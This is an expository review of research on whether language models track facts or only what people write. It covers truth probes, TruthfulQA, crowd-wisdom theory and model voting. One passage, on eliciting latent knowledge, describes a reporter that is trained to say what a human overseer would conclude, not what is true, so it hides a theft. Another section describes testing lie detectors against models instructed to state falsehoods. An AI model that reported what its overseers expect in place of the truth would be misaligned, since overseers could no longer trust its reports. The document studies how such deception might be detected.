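Gurnee and Tegmark cite a 2012 study by Louwerse and Benesh, which found that the text of *The Lord of the Rings* encodes the layout of Middle-earth. Middle-earth is fictional, so that map can only be a map of what Tolkien wrote. A map of the real Earth and a map of what people write about it are identical wherever the writers are right, so no accuracy score can distinguish them. Editing the time neuron leaves the same ambiguity, because the model would change its answer whether the neuron stood for a date or for the way people write about the music of a certain decade.

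Barenholtz recommends testing places and people whose described location or date is not what their names and associations would suggest. Cayenne, for instance, uses the euro and elects members of the French parliament, but it is in South America. Researchers could also edit a place's location inside the model and check which of the model's other claims about it change. If a probe has found latitude, moving Lisbon north should make the model describe longer June days there but still say that its people speak Portuguese. If the model also wrote that they spoke Danish, the probe would have found something closer to a set of traits that northern places share.

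These tests can distinguish geometry from loose association, but a model can also learn geometry from text, since Wikipedia gives coordinates for many places. Testing whether a model represents the Earth or only people's descriptions of it requires a case where the descriptions are wrong. Many European maps of the seventeenth century showed California as an island, and a model trained only on writing from that period would probably repeat the mistake. But if the writing included travellers' reports of reaching California overland, a model that represented the land itself might place California on the mainland, even though other texts called it an island.

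Evidence that models represent people's states of mind faces the same difficulty. Barenholtz tested whether averaged word vectors could identify which of twelve emotions a short story was about when the story never named the emotion. They did so 41% to 51% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing. Probes for whether a statement is true raise a similar doubt.

### Models of appropriate text

Ruyant, in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, argues that language models represent a class of "appropriate" texts, which the developers define, and do not directly represent the world. Ruyant favours the view that norms of use determine what a model represents. Resemblance is not enough, because a badly drawn map of Lisbon is still a map of Lisbon. The user's intentions are not enough either, since a tourist who tries to find her way around Brussels with that map is misusing it.

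Developers filter the training text and later use people's ratings. Both practices fit this account because they help define which texts count as appropriate. The model's output is an example of the kind of text its developers want, but usually one that nobody has written. Ruyant concludes that talking to a chatbot means taking part in a fiction, although its words can have real effects once people adopt them.

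This view is compatible with a network that tracks frost. An appropriate answer about the orchard is usually true, and producing it may require a representation of the weather. Researchers use the probes and edits to study what is inside the network, but on Ruyant's account, what the network represents also depends on how people use it. If hospitals adopted a chatbot as their official reference for drug doses, it might come to represent drug doses even if no number in the network changed, so no probe could detect the difference.

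## Telling what is true from what people say

A model that has learned what people say and one that has learned the facts give different answers only where people's beliefs are wrong, as in the two middle rows of this table.

| The statement is | Example question | Answer of a model that follows what people say | Answer of a model that follows the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and widely believed | Does the Earth go round the Sun? | Yes | Yes |
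| True and not widely believed | Can first cousins marry in California? | No | Yes |
| False and widely believed | Does cracking your knuckles cause arthritis? | Yes | No |
| False and not widely believed | Do cats lay eggs? | No | No |

The predictions are less firm than the table suggests. On Andreas's view, the answer depends on who seems to be writing, so a model that represented only writers should still answer "no" to the knuckle question if the prompt reads like a medical textbook. A model that represented joints accurately might answer "yes" if the prompt reads like gossip, because next-token prediction rewards the answer that is likely in that kind of text. Researchers have therefore studied models' internal activity as well as their answers.

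### Questions that people get wrong

The best-known test of the two middle rows is *TruthfulQA*, by Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021). They wrote 817 questions, in 38 categories such as health and law, that some people would answer falsely because of a misconception. They call a model's false answer an imitative falsehood if it is a likely answer in the text the model learned from. A model that learns its training text better should produce more imitative falsehoods but fewer arithmetic errors, such as GPT-3's answer of 14,812 for 1,241 times 123, which is 152,643.

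The results in 2021 matched that expectation. A person with internet access gave true answers to 94% of a sample of 250 questions. The best model, the largest GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, scored 58%. Uninformative answers such as "No comment" counted as truthful, and only 21% of the model's answers were both true and informative, compared with 87% of the person's. Larger models generally did worse. For example, when asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest GPT-3 predicted seven years of bad luck, while the smallest answered only that you smash a mirror. In one family, the largest model was 17% less truthful than one a sixtieth of its size.

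Small models could avoid falsehoods by writing nothing useful, but this does not fully explain why they did better, because larger models also did worse when they only had to choose between given answers. When Lin and colleagues changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, larger models did better, so size evidently hurt on questions where people hold misconceptions. The scores exaggerate how often GPT-3 erred in general, since the researchers threw out draft questions that it consistently got right.

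*Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) reports that current models approach the human score on the 2025 two-choice version of the test. This improvement does not show that the models have learned to tell fact from belief. Developers now train models on examples and ratings that favour accurate answers, which can teach a model to avoid folklore. The questions and their reference answers have also been public since 2021, so they may be in the training text.

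The wording of an answer is also a good clue to whether it is true. The questions concern misconceptions, so the true answer is often a denial. Namjoo and colleagues built a simple classifier that used only six features of each answer, such as its length and its number of negations, and no information from the questions. It separated true answers from false ones with 68.9% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. They also cite a small language model that reached 83% after training on the answers alone.

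Even without these problems, the test could not show which of the two views is right. Each reference answer came with a supporting source, often a Wikipedia page, so a model could get full marks by imitating the people who write such sources.

### What is so and what a person would conclude

Harder questions may not help if people have to supply the answers. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. Its predictor forecasts what a security camera will show, and its reporter uses the predictor's internal activity to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People train the reporter by watching videos and giving the answers they think are right.

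Training could produce two different kinds of reporter. A "direct translator" puts what the predictor represents about the room into words. A "human simulator" predicts what a person watching the video would conclude and gives that as its answer. In the version of the example below, the first three rows occur in training and the last occurs only afterwards.

| What happens | What the video shows | The person's answer | Direct translator | Human simulator |
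|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody enters | The diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes the diamond | An empty pedestal | No | No | No |
| A thief takes it and hangs a crooked photograph of it before the lens | An obvious photograph | No | No | No |
| A thief takes it and hangs a perfect photograph | What looks like the diamond | Yes | No | Yes |

Suppose both reporters give their chosen answer a probability of 0.99. Each then has a loss of 0.01 on every training video, so training does not favour either, and the owner does not find out which one she has until the diamond is gone.

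Human labeling mistakes make this problem worse. If the person mislabels one training video in a hundred, and the human simulator predicts that mistake, its average loss stays at 0.010. The direct translator gives the mistaken label a probability of only 0.01, so its loss on that video is 4.6 and its average loss rises to 0.056. Training would then push the system towards the human simulator.

A chatbot trained on people's ratings is in much the same position as the reporter. If its raters believe that cracking knuckles causes arthritis, it gets a better rating for agreeing with them. But Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor already represents what is happening in the room, because it could not otherwise forecast the video. Researchers studying a language model first have to find out whether anything inside it distinguishes what is true from what people say.

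### Looking for a marker of truth

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to find such a marker without telling their probe any answers. They gave a network each yes-or-no question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and recorded its internal activity. They subtracted the average activity for each ending, so that the probe could not simply detect the word. The probe then gave the two versions probabilities of being true, *p*₊ and *p*₋, and software adjusted it to minimise

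[*p*₊ − (1 − *p*₋)]² + min(*p*₊, *p*₋)².

The probabilities of a statement and its negation should add up to one, and the first term penalizes any departure from that. The second term penalizes indecision. The two terms total 0.01 for probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, 0.25 for two probabilities of 0.5, and 1.45 for two of 0.9.

Over ten datasets and five models, the method was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers. Burns and colleagues also put wrongly answered questions before each new one to mislead the models into further mistakes. The accuracy of the most affected model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the method's accuracy on that model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. They had apparently found something in the network that did not follow its output.

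The probe may have found something other than truth. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions can satisfy the formula perfectly. For example, a probe that outputs 1 and 0 for questions that mention fruit, and 0 and 1 for the rest, makes both terms zero.

Their experiments showed that this happens in practice. They asked a network with 70 billion parameters whether film reviews were positive, and randomly added the word "Banana" or "Shed" to each prompt. The probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, and many of them perfectly distinguished the prompts with "Banana" from those with "Shed". When the prompt instead included the opinion of someone called Alice, the probes' outputs matched her opinion. In a subtler version of the prompt, Alice always gives wrong answers about companies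 because she dislikes capitalism, and nearly half of the probes gave the answer she would have given.

Farquhar and colleagues admit that a probe in the film experiment may have detected only whether two words in the prompt matched, not anything about Alice's beliefs. Their broader worry would remain even so, because representing the beliefs of various political groups and famous people should help a network predict internet text, and each of those sets of beliefs could be as consistent as the truth.

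Probes trained on correct answers did well in all of these experiments. However, *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, a 2025 paper on such probes, points out that the answers used as labels record what researchers know, which may not be what the model knows. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) acknowledges that its probes probably capture an overlap between widely accepted belief and fact. A probe trained on statements like those in the first and last rows of the opening table could not separate widely accepted belief from fact.

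The questions from *TruthfulQA* separate what is true from what people say to some extent. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), probes scored 0.80 to 0.94 on those questions, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Methods based on the models' output probabilities scored 0.44 to 0.64, because the models assigned high probabilities to the misconceptions. On more ordinary questions, the two approaches did about equally well. So the networks contained information about which answers were right that their output did not reflect. But part of the probes' score may come from wording, since the six surface features reach 0.715 on the same kind of scale.

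*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) uses the term "perfect aliasing" for examples in which two properties always occur together, as when a model lies whenever it is instructed to and never otherwise. On such examples, a probe for the instruction is indistinguishable from a probe for lying.

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) separated what is true from what a character believes. For each of 15 historical characters, they collected falsehoods that people of the time believed, such as that an invisible "aether" carries light waves, and falsehoods on similar topics that those people would have rejected. They then trained Llama 3.3 70B to speak as each character and applied a truth probe, scaled so that the average false statement scores 0 and the average true statement scores 1.

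Truths that Darwin would have accepted scored 0.86. Falsehoods he would have believed scored 0.43, and only 0.05 of that came from the role-play training. When challenged, the model stood by the truths 65% of the time and the falsehoods 14% of the time. The direction in the network's activity that separated falsehoods he would have believed from those he would have rejected was almost unrelated to the direction for truth (a cosine of −0.003, where 1 would mean the same direction). Playing Darwin seems to have changed the model's text much more than whatever the probe measures.

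Sturgeon and colleagues also tried a more intensive training method that instils a character's whole outlook. The model then defended the old falsehoods 62% of the time, and the falsehoods' probe scores rose by 0.12. *Believe It or Not* (2025) trained models on documents that asserted invented facts. These facts then scored more like known truths than known falsehoods on standard truth probes. The marker can evidently reflect the training text even when the text is wrong.

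von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, put eight earlier probes through three tests, each of which set truth against something that usually accompanies it:

- **Likelihood.** The prompt contained wrongly answered questions and a scoring rule that rewarded false answers, which made a false answer more probable than the true one.
- **A character's belief.** The model played someone who privately held a false belief, for example that 7 × 6 = 13, without any instruction to express it.
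- **Obedience.** The prompt asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets. The true answer, "(13)", broke the rule, and the false one, "[11]", followed it.

All eight probes failed at least one test. A new probe, trained on elementary facts that included answers conflicting with an instruction, passed all three. This is good evidence that models represent something other than how likely a statement is to appear in text, whether it follows an instruction, or whether the current character believes it.

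Von Klinski and colleagues define a lie as a statement that contradicts what the model consistently says in its normal role as an assistant, and they discarded questions the assistant got wrong. Sturgeon and colleagues judge truth by modern consensus. Neither study can therefore distinguish a marker of truth from a marker of what well-informed people now believe. That would require questions that even the well-informed writers in the training text get wrong.

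### A truthful kind of writer

Nobody labels pretraining text as true or false, so any such marker needs an explanation. Ravfogel and colleagues' finding that false statements cluster within articles provides part of it. In *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) extend this idea to writers. They suggest that writers who are usually right also share other traits, such as a formal style and agreement on certain facts. A network can learn to recognise this group, which they call a truthful persona. It then answers truthfully when the context suggests that a member of the group is writing.

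The first test of this used Alpaca, an early chatbot model, and the questions from *TruthfulQA*. A probe given only the network's activity on the question, before any answer existed, could predict better than chance whether the answer would be truthful. Its F1 score, a common measure of a classifier's accuracy, peaked at about 65%. The network may have inferred from the question what sort of writer would answer it.

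Joshi and colleagues then trained Alpaca on true answers to 80% of the questions and tested it on the rest, which concerned unrelated facts. The share of truthful answers rose from 39% to 74%. Training on false answers lowered it to 10%, and training on ordinary trivia did not raise it. Learning that blood type does not determine personality can't teach a model anything about the climate, so they conclude that the training switched the model to a more truthful persona.

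A simpler explanation is that Alpaca learned to answer "no". The researchers note that "no" is often correct on this test, and later work on surface features supports their point. On a separate set of questions about misconceptions, the gain was only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error.

In their other experiment, the researchers controlled the writers by using a program to generate the equations. The equations contained made-up operators, each with two possible meanings, such as addition and subtraction, and the researchers chose one meaning at random as the true one. They trained a small network on equations labelled with their writers' names, and some writers never used the fourth operator in training. When the other writers included a group that was nearly always right, the network predicted that a writer who had been right about the first three operators would be right about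 the fourth. When each of the other writers was right about a different mixture of operators, the network mostly predicted a false answer, even for the most truthful writer.

Probes decoded both the true and the false answer from this network's activity with 79% to 100% accuracy, whichever kind of writer the equation came from. Their accuracy was below 50% for answers to an unrelated operation. The network apparently computed both answers and used the writer's name to select one. If large models work the same way, they represent both the facts and the people who get them wrong.

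The equations did not show which meaning was the true one, however. The network could learn only that some writers agree with one another, and writers who shared the same errors would have looked just as coherent. Real text also doesn't come labelled with its writers' names. Joshi and colleagues accept that, if their hypothesis is right, a model could not be truthful about matters on which its training text contains no true statements.

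### Learning which sources to rely on

Recognising a reliable writer helps a model choose an answer, and could also affect how much the model learns from what that writer says next. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested this with a 2.8-billion-parameter model. They trained it on questions about famous people, with their names replaced by meaningless aliases. Other training examples gave an identity for each alias and began with one of two random strings, which stood for two sources. One source was always right and the other always wrong, so if the reliable source identified "xyz" as Cleopatra, the answer to what xyz did was "queen".

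In a second stage, the model trained only on new identifications from both sources, with no questions to show which were correct. Its answers about the new people then reflected the reliable source's statements more than the unreliable source's. The difference was small but statistically clear. It first appeared in models with about a billion parameters and was greater in larger ones.

The researchers also varied how reliable the better source was. When both sources were right half the time, the model did not distinguish between them. When the better source was right 95% of the time, the model absorbed its occasional errors more than the other source's occasional truths.

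When Krasheninnikov and colleagues asked the model directly who an alias stood for, it did better on identifications from a new source than on those from the reliable one. This result remains unexplained, though the model may have mainly learned to discount the unreliable source. The experiments also used only artificial data, so we can't infer from them how strong the effect is in ordinary pretraining.

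In this experiment, "reliable" meant consistent with the rest of the training text. The researchers warn that a popular conspiracy theory or common misunderstanding could make a bad source look consistent. A model that learned this way might rightly discount a crank who blamed the dead blossom of 1887 on a comet, but it would also discount the one grower who correctly identified blight if everyone else in the valley had written "frost".

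## How a model trained on many people can outperform each of them

The most common answer in a crowd is often better than a typical member's, and sometimes better than anyone's, although the grower who writes "blight" is occasionally right when the rest of the valley has written "frost". A model trained to imitate many people can gain the crowd's advantage. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) use the title word for cases where a model outscores the best of the people it learned from on a task, and they prove several results about when this can happen.

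### Why perfect imitation gives an average score

Suppose that *k* writers answer the same questions. Writer *i* gives the answer *y* to the question *x* with probability *f*ᵢ(*y* | *x*), and R(*f*ᵢ) is that writer's average score on a test. A model *h* transcends the writers if

R(*h*) > R(*f*ᵢ) for every writer *i*.

Zhang and colleagues prove that a model sampled at a temperature of 1 can never outperform the best of the writers it learned from. They assume that the model has unlimited text and learns it perfectly, and that each writer is equally likely to have answered any given question.

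1. As with the 60/40 split between "frost" and "blight", the model gets its lowest loss by matching the writers as a group. Its probability for each answer is therefore the average of theirs: *h*(*y* | *x*) = [*f*₁(*y* | *x*) + … + *f*ₖ(*y* | *x*)] / *k*.
2. Drawing an answer from these probabilities is the same as picking a writer at random and using that writer's answer.
3. The model's expected score is therefore the average of the writers' scores.
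4. An average can't exceed the highest number in it, so the model can't beat the best writer.

A lower temperature can change the result. Suppose three growers diagnose dead blossom by choosing among frost, blight, hail and drought. One always recognises frost, another blight and the third hail. Each picks one of the four answers at random when faced with any other cause. If frost, blight and hail are equally common and drought never happens, each grower is right half the time (1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 1/4).

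A model that imitates the growers perfectly gives the right answer a probability of 1/2 and each wrong answer 1/6, because the specialist always gives the same answer while the guesses vary. At temperature 1, the model is right half the time, like the growers. It is right 75% of the time at temperature 0.5, and almost always right near temperature zero.

Zhang and colleagues prove that sampling at a low temperature lets a model outperform any group of writers who each know one area and guess elsewhere, provided the test covers at least two of the areas. It also lets a model outperform a single writer who knows the answers but makes random mistakes. In general, a model sampled at a low enough temperature outperforms the best writer exactly when always choosing its most probable answers would do so.

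### Condorcet's theorem and shared mistakes

Always giving the most probable answer amounts to holding a vote among the writers. In the eighteenth century, the French mathematician Condorcet worked out how often such votes are right. Suppose three people choose between two answers, and each is independently right 60% of the time. All three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432. The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time, or about 98% with 101 such people.

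This result depends on people making mistakes independently. Suppose instead that 60% of people share one misconception about a question and the other 40% know the answer. A majority vote among three people picked at random is right 35% of the time, and a vote among 101 is right about 2% of the time. A model that imitated this population would give the right answer 40% of the time at temperature 1, but almost never at a temperature near zero.

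Most crowds fall between these two cases. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* is one of several recent papers to extend Condorcet's reasoning to partly shared mistakes. That 2026 paper gives the variance of the share of *N* voters who are right as

*p*(1 − *p*)/*N* × [1 + (*N* − 1)ρ],

where *p* is each voter's chance of being right and ρ is the average correlation between two voters. The crowd is then worth roughly *N* / [1 + (*N* − 1)ρ] independent voters. With a correlation of just 0.1, 101 people are worth about nine, whose majority would be right 73% of the time instead of 98%. No crowd with that correlation is worth more than ten.

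Real crowds often perform less well than Condorcet's figures imply. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, cites analyses of professional forecasters in which a simple average was often only modestly better than a forecaster picked at random. Douven also points out that a crowd's performance depends on whether people's errors are correlated, not on how widely their answers vary.

### Chess players with a cap on their rating

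Zhang and colleagues tested their theory on chess, where ratings measure skill. They trained networks with 50 million parameters on games from Lichess, a free chess site, using only games by players rated below 1000, 1300 or 1500. The training data included the moves and result of each game, but not the board, the rules or the players' ratings. Each network then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish, set to three strengths.

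At a temperature of 0.001, the networks trained on players with ratings capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. Neither exceeded its cap at high temperatures. The network trained on players with ratings capped at 1500 did not exceed its cap at all.

Most of the gain came from a few positions. By Stockfish's estimate, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the chance of winning by about 2 percentage points in an average position, but by more than 5 in some. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak player often plays sensibly until one serious blunder. If different players blunder in different ways, the sensible move is still the most common one, so the model picks it at low temperature.

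The paper attributes the 1500 network's failure to a lack of variety in its training games. In positions that occurred more than a hundred times, players' moves varied most in the games capped at 1000 and least in those capped at 1500. A player rated 1000 may resemble a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, whereas a 1500 player may lack ideas that a 2000 player has. This explanation is plausible, but three networks are not much evidence for it. A network of this size might also be unable to play much above 1500, whatever games it learns from.

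The researchers also lowered the temperature of ordinary language models answering questions about Wikipedia passages, and the models' scores improved. The researchers did not compare those scores with the abilities of the people who wrote the training text, so this experiment doesn't show transcendence.

### Three ways to do better than the writers

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, add two other ways for a model to outperform its sources.

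| What the model does | What it needs from the writers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Averages out errors ("skill denoising") | They cover the same questions and make different mistakes | Growers misremember the date of a frost, each in a different way |
| Draws on whoever knows ("skill selection") | Those who know a subject write more about it | A plant pathologist writes most of the text about blight |
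| Combines facts no one person held ("skill generalization") | Their facts fit together, and the text shows how to combine facts | One letter names the orchard that supplied a cider maker, and another says frost ruined that orchard |

To test these ideas, the researchers built a set of roughly 54,500 facts about 25,000 fictional people, places and things. Simulated experts wrote paragraphs about them, and the researchers trained a small language model on those paragraphs. The model then had to complete sentences such as "The place of death of Glimmerhold is".

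In the test of averaging, each expert knew 20% of the facts and held a randomly chosen false belief about each of the rest. A model trained on 100 such experts completed over 80% of the sentences correctly at temperature zero, but only about 20% at temperature 1. The right answer did not need a majority, because about 20 experts gave it for a typical fact and the other 80 gave many different wrong answers.

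### When the people who know write more

Drawing on whoever knows can work even at temperature 1, because it drops the assumption that everyone is equally likely to write about everything. Abreu and colleagues' Theorem 2.1 gives a condition for two writers, *a* and *b*. Let *r*ₓ(*a*) be the expected score of *a* on question *x*, and let *g*(*a* | *x*) be the probability that a piece of text about *x* comes from *a*. A perfect imitator can beat both writers only if

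E[(*r*ₓ(*a*) − *r*ₓ(*b*)) × (*g*(*a* | *x*) − *g*(*b* | *x*))] > 0,

where E is the average over the test questions. In words, whoever is better on a question must also tend to write more about it. The proof is short. Beating *b* requires E[*g*(*a* | *x*)(*r*ₓ(*a*) − *r*ₓ(*b*))] to be positive, and beating *a* requires the same with the letters swapped. Adding the two expressions gives the theorem.

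Suppose one grower is right about frost 90% of the time and about blight 50% of the time, while another is right about frost 50% of the time and about blight 90% of the time. On a test with equal numbers of frost and blight questions, each scores 70%.

| Share of the text on each subject by the grower who knows it | Left side of the condition | Imitator's score |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.24 | 82% |
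| 50% | 0 | 70% |
| 20% | −0.24 | 58% |

The condition is necessary but not sufficient. Suppose one grower is right 90% of the time about everything, the other is right 50% of the time, and the better one writes 80% of the text. The left side is again 0.24 and the imitator again scores 82%, but this time that is below the better grower's 90%.

In the experiment, Abreu and colleagues divided the facts into 5,000 subjects and made the experts more likely to write about what they knew. With enough experts, the model came close to perfect accuracy even when each expert knew only 1% of the facts. Its accuracy rose as the experts kept more strictly to their own subjects. However, the false beliefs were again random, so averaging may explain part of the accuracy. The experiment did not test whether a few specialists can outweigh a misconception that everyone else shares.

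### Combining what different people know

Abreu and colleagues tested whether a model could answer questions that no single expert could. They trained a larger model, with a billion parameters, on text from experts who each knew one subject. Each test question required one fact from each of two subjects, such as who governs the place where Glimmerhold died. The model had learned nearly all the separate facts, and its training included 80,000 examples of combining two facts from the same subject. It answered 34% of the questions correctly, compared with 20% for a rule that guessed the most common answer of the right type. Rephrasing the training paragraphs in varied ways raised the model's accuracy to 37%.

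When the model wrote down the intermediate fact first, its accuracy rose to over 60%. Each step then needed only one fact, which the model could draw from whichever expert had known it.

The researchers attribute the ability to combine facts to a preference for simplicity. A network can memorise every combined answer separately, or it can store the basic facts and a rule for combining them. The second solution is simpler once the number of combined examples exceeds the number of basic facts plus a fixed amount for the complexity of the rule. The experiment had 80,000 examples and about 54,500 facts, yet the model answered only a third of the questions correctly when it did not write out its steps. Unless the fixed amount is large, the preference for simplicity in real networks seems to be weaker than this explanation requires.

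### Copied text

Many web documents that appear to be independent accounts are copies of one another. *Olmo 3* reports that removing duplicates, near-copies and repeated boilerplate cut a collection of 38.7 billion web documents to 9.7 billion. The amount of copying differs greatly between sources. In *From Zero to Hero* (2026), a single deduplication procedure removed 22.4% of the documents in a collection of Armenian news but only 0.9% of those in a similar Russian collection.

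Some developers deliberately give more weight to documents that have many copies on the web. The *xGen-small Technical Report* (2025) describes a common practice of leaving some near-duplicates in the training data, which has this effect. *FineWeb2* (2025) removed the copies but then repeated some documents according to how many copies it had found. People may copy good documents more often than bad ones, but the copies add no new observations.

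Deduplication software looks for similar wording, so it misses a claim repeated in different words. Suppose 101 web pages about a frost all derive from three letters, each independently right 60% of the time. The majority of the pages will be right at most 65% of the time, however different they look.

More and more web pages also contain text from earlier language models. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimate that 24% of web pages had some AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, and that the share was rising by about 8 percentage points a year. The figure was 12% on the most widely linked sites and 28% on the least linked. Someone's account of her own orchard is still new first-hand evidence if she used a chatbot to polish it, but a page whose facts came from the chatbot may only repeat what other people had already written.

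### Errors that many people make

People can also make the same mistake without copying one another. Krestnikov tested how this affects a model by training small networks on 5,000 mathematics problems, each solved once correctly and once incorrectly. The errors were random in one version of the text, while in the other they followed the same false rule for every problem of a given type. A model that only matched the frequencies would give the correct solution a probability of one half.

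Krestnikov (2026) reports in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* that a network with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 59% of the time when the errors in its training text were random and 49% when they followed a rule. At near-zero temperature, answers to test problems were right 53% of the time after training on random errors and 36% after training on errors that followed a rule. When false solutions followed a rule and made up 60% of the text, the network preferred the false solution to the true one in 72% of pairs. When they made up 80%, it did so in 90% of pairs.

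Networks with up to 3 billion parameters showed the same contrast between random and rule-based errors. The one exception was a false rule that affected only the first multiplication in a problem, which the networks favored slightly less than the truth. Krestnikov has no explanation for this. The experiments suggest that training can weaken errors that are hard to predict but offers little protection against mistakes that people make consistently.

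Models make some of the same mistakes that people tend to make. Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk (2025), in *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?*, gave models 3,202 multiple-choice questions that students had already answered. When a model was wrong, it chose the students' most popular wrong answer about half the time, and up to 59% of the time for some models. Choosing randomly among the three wrong options would have matched it a third of the time. The models may have learned these mistakes from text, but a cleverly written wrong option could also mislead students and models independently.

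Different models also share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. This may be because better models have averaged out the scattered mistakes in their training text, so their remaining errors are mostly ones that are widespread in that text.

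A vote among models can therefore add surprisingly little:

- In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models that assigned labels such as "contradiction" to about 1,000 items were worth about 2.2 independent voters. All nine were wrong on 51 items, where independent errors would have produced less than one such case.
- *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but the vote often failed to pick it.
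- Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that 67 models all failed the same 5.2% of mathematics problems, compared with the 2.3% one would predict from how often pairs of models failed together. The figure rests on only 17 problems.

These studies measure how much models' errors overlap, which is only indirect evidence about the people who wrote their training text. Difficult questions or mistakes in the answer keys could also make many models appear wrong at once.

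Voting works better when the models are chosen for diversity. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared groups chosen this way with equally capable groups, and the diverse groups' votes were wrong less often on all ten benchmarks. They gave 4.3 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test, but only 0.18 fewer on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about popular misconceptions.

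### Who does the writing

Theorem 2.1 also requires that people who know a subject write more about it. On social media, a small minority of users writes most of the text, and they may not be experts. *Disproportionate Voices* (2025) cites a rule of thumb that about 90% of users read without contributing. *Tu crois que c'est vrai ?* (2025) describes a 2019 study by Gibson in which the most active 1% of commenters wrote 34.5% of all comments and the most active 10% wrote two-thirds.

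Medical posts show how this can go wrong. *Pharmacological topics of interest for young people* examined 121 TikTok videos about medicines, of which influencers had made 53 and doctors 25. *Evaluating the quality of social media content* scored posts about a liver disease for accuracy, giving health professionals 78% and laypeople 55%. If professionals wrote a fifth of such posts and laypeople the rest, a model that imitated them all perfectly would score about 60%. *Assessment of information quality in the largest Danish Facebook group* found that 12% of comments in a group for people with asthma and allergies were misleading and only 11% were useful.

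However, training sets contain much more than social media. Doctors write textbooks, journal articles and hospital leaflets, and developers' filters tend to favour such text. The model also conditions on the whole prompt, not just its topic. If a question about liver disease reads like part of a medical textbook, the most likely continuation is one a doctor would write, even if laypeople have written more about the disease overall. Joshi and colleagues' work on truthful personas suggests that training a model to answer truthfully may have a similar effect whatever the prompt looks like.

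### Outperforming people without observing anything

A model can achieve these results without any contact with the world except through what people write. Suppose 101 growers independently judge whether frost or blight killed a crop, and each has a 60% chance of being right. A program that cannot tell frost from blight can take the majority answer and be right about 98% of the time. A chatbot may therefore outscore every expert on an exam because it accurately models what people say.

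Transcendence is easier still on a broad exam, because the definition compares the model with the best single person over the whole test. Abreu and colleagues mention a chatbot that discusses cryptography, international law and Dostoevsky equally well. Hardly anyone could match it on all three, although a specialist might do better on any one of them.

Pooling many people's answers may still require some model of the world. After about the fifteenth move, most chess positions in the Lichess games are unique, so there are no other players' moves from the same position to pool. A network can combine the players' choices only by identifying which positions are alike, and Zhang and colleagues found that their network's internal activity reflected, among other things, which side was ahead. Growers also write about the same event in different ways. One mentions brown petals, another complains about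 the price of cider, and a third writes that the cold took everything. To pool their evidence, a model has to infer that they are writing about the same event, and representing the event is one way to do that.

A vote cannot correct a mistake that most of the voters share. If most people in the valley wrote "frost", a model needs other evidence to reject it, such as a printed table of temperatures showing that the night was mild. Zhang and colleagues stress that removing errors doesn't show that a model can find solutions beyond any human expert.

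## Measured comparisons between models and individual people

The claim that AI beats people could mean that a model is more accurate than the average person, the best individual or the majority vote of a group. Suppose a model pools what a valley's growers wrote and diagnoses dead blossom correctly 80% of the time. If the average grower is right 60% of the time, the best grower 75% and the majority vote 90%, the model is better than any one grower but worse than their vote.

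Whether a model beats the average forecaster depends on which forecasters are counted. The Metaculus Cup is a seasonal forecasting contest open to people and AI systems. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that a program built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 placed 33rd in the spring 2026 Cup when ranked against 1,130 people, in the top 3%. But points add up over the contest, so anyone who answered only a few questions had little chance of placing high. Among the 54 people who forecast on more than three-quarters of the questions, the program also placed 33rd, in the bottom half.

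A model may outscore a person for several reasons. It may have been trained on more text than anyone could read, or its training may have averaged out the mistakes of many writers. It may have searched the web during the test. Post-training may have taught it to work through problems. Or the test questions or their answers may have been in the training text, which is called contamination.

### Forecasting events before they happen

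Forecasting questions give the best protection against contamination, because their answers don't exist yet and so can't be in the training data. Metaculus, the organisation behind the Cup, also runs FutureEval, a contest in which bots (programs that put questions to language models) compete with ten professional forecasters. A typical question was how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter of 2026.

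In its analysis of the spring 2026 contest, Metaculus compares two teams, the professionals and the ten best bots. On yes-or-no questions, a team's forecast is the median of its members' probabilities. Metaculus picks the bots by their results on other questions, so a bot can't get onto the team through lucky guesses on the questions both teams answer. It hides the professionals' forecasts from the bots, but the bots can search the news.

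The score on a yes-or-no question is

100 × ln (*p*(bots) / *p*(professionals)),

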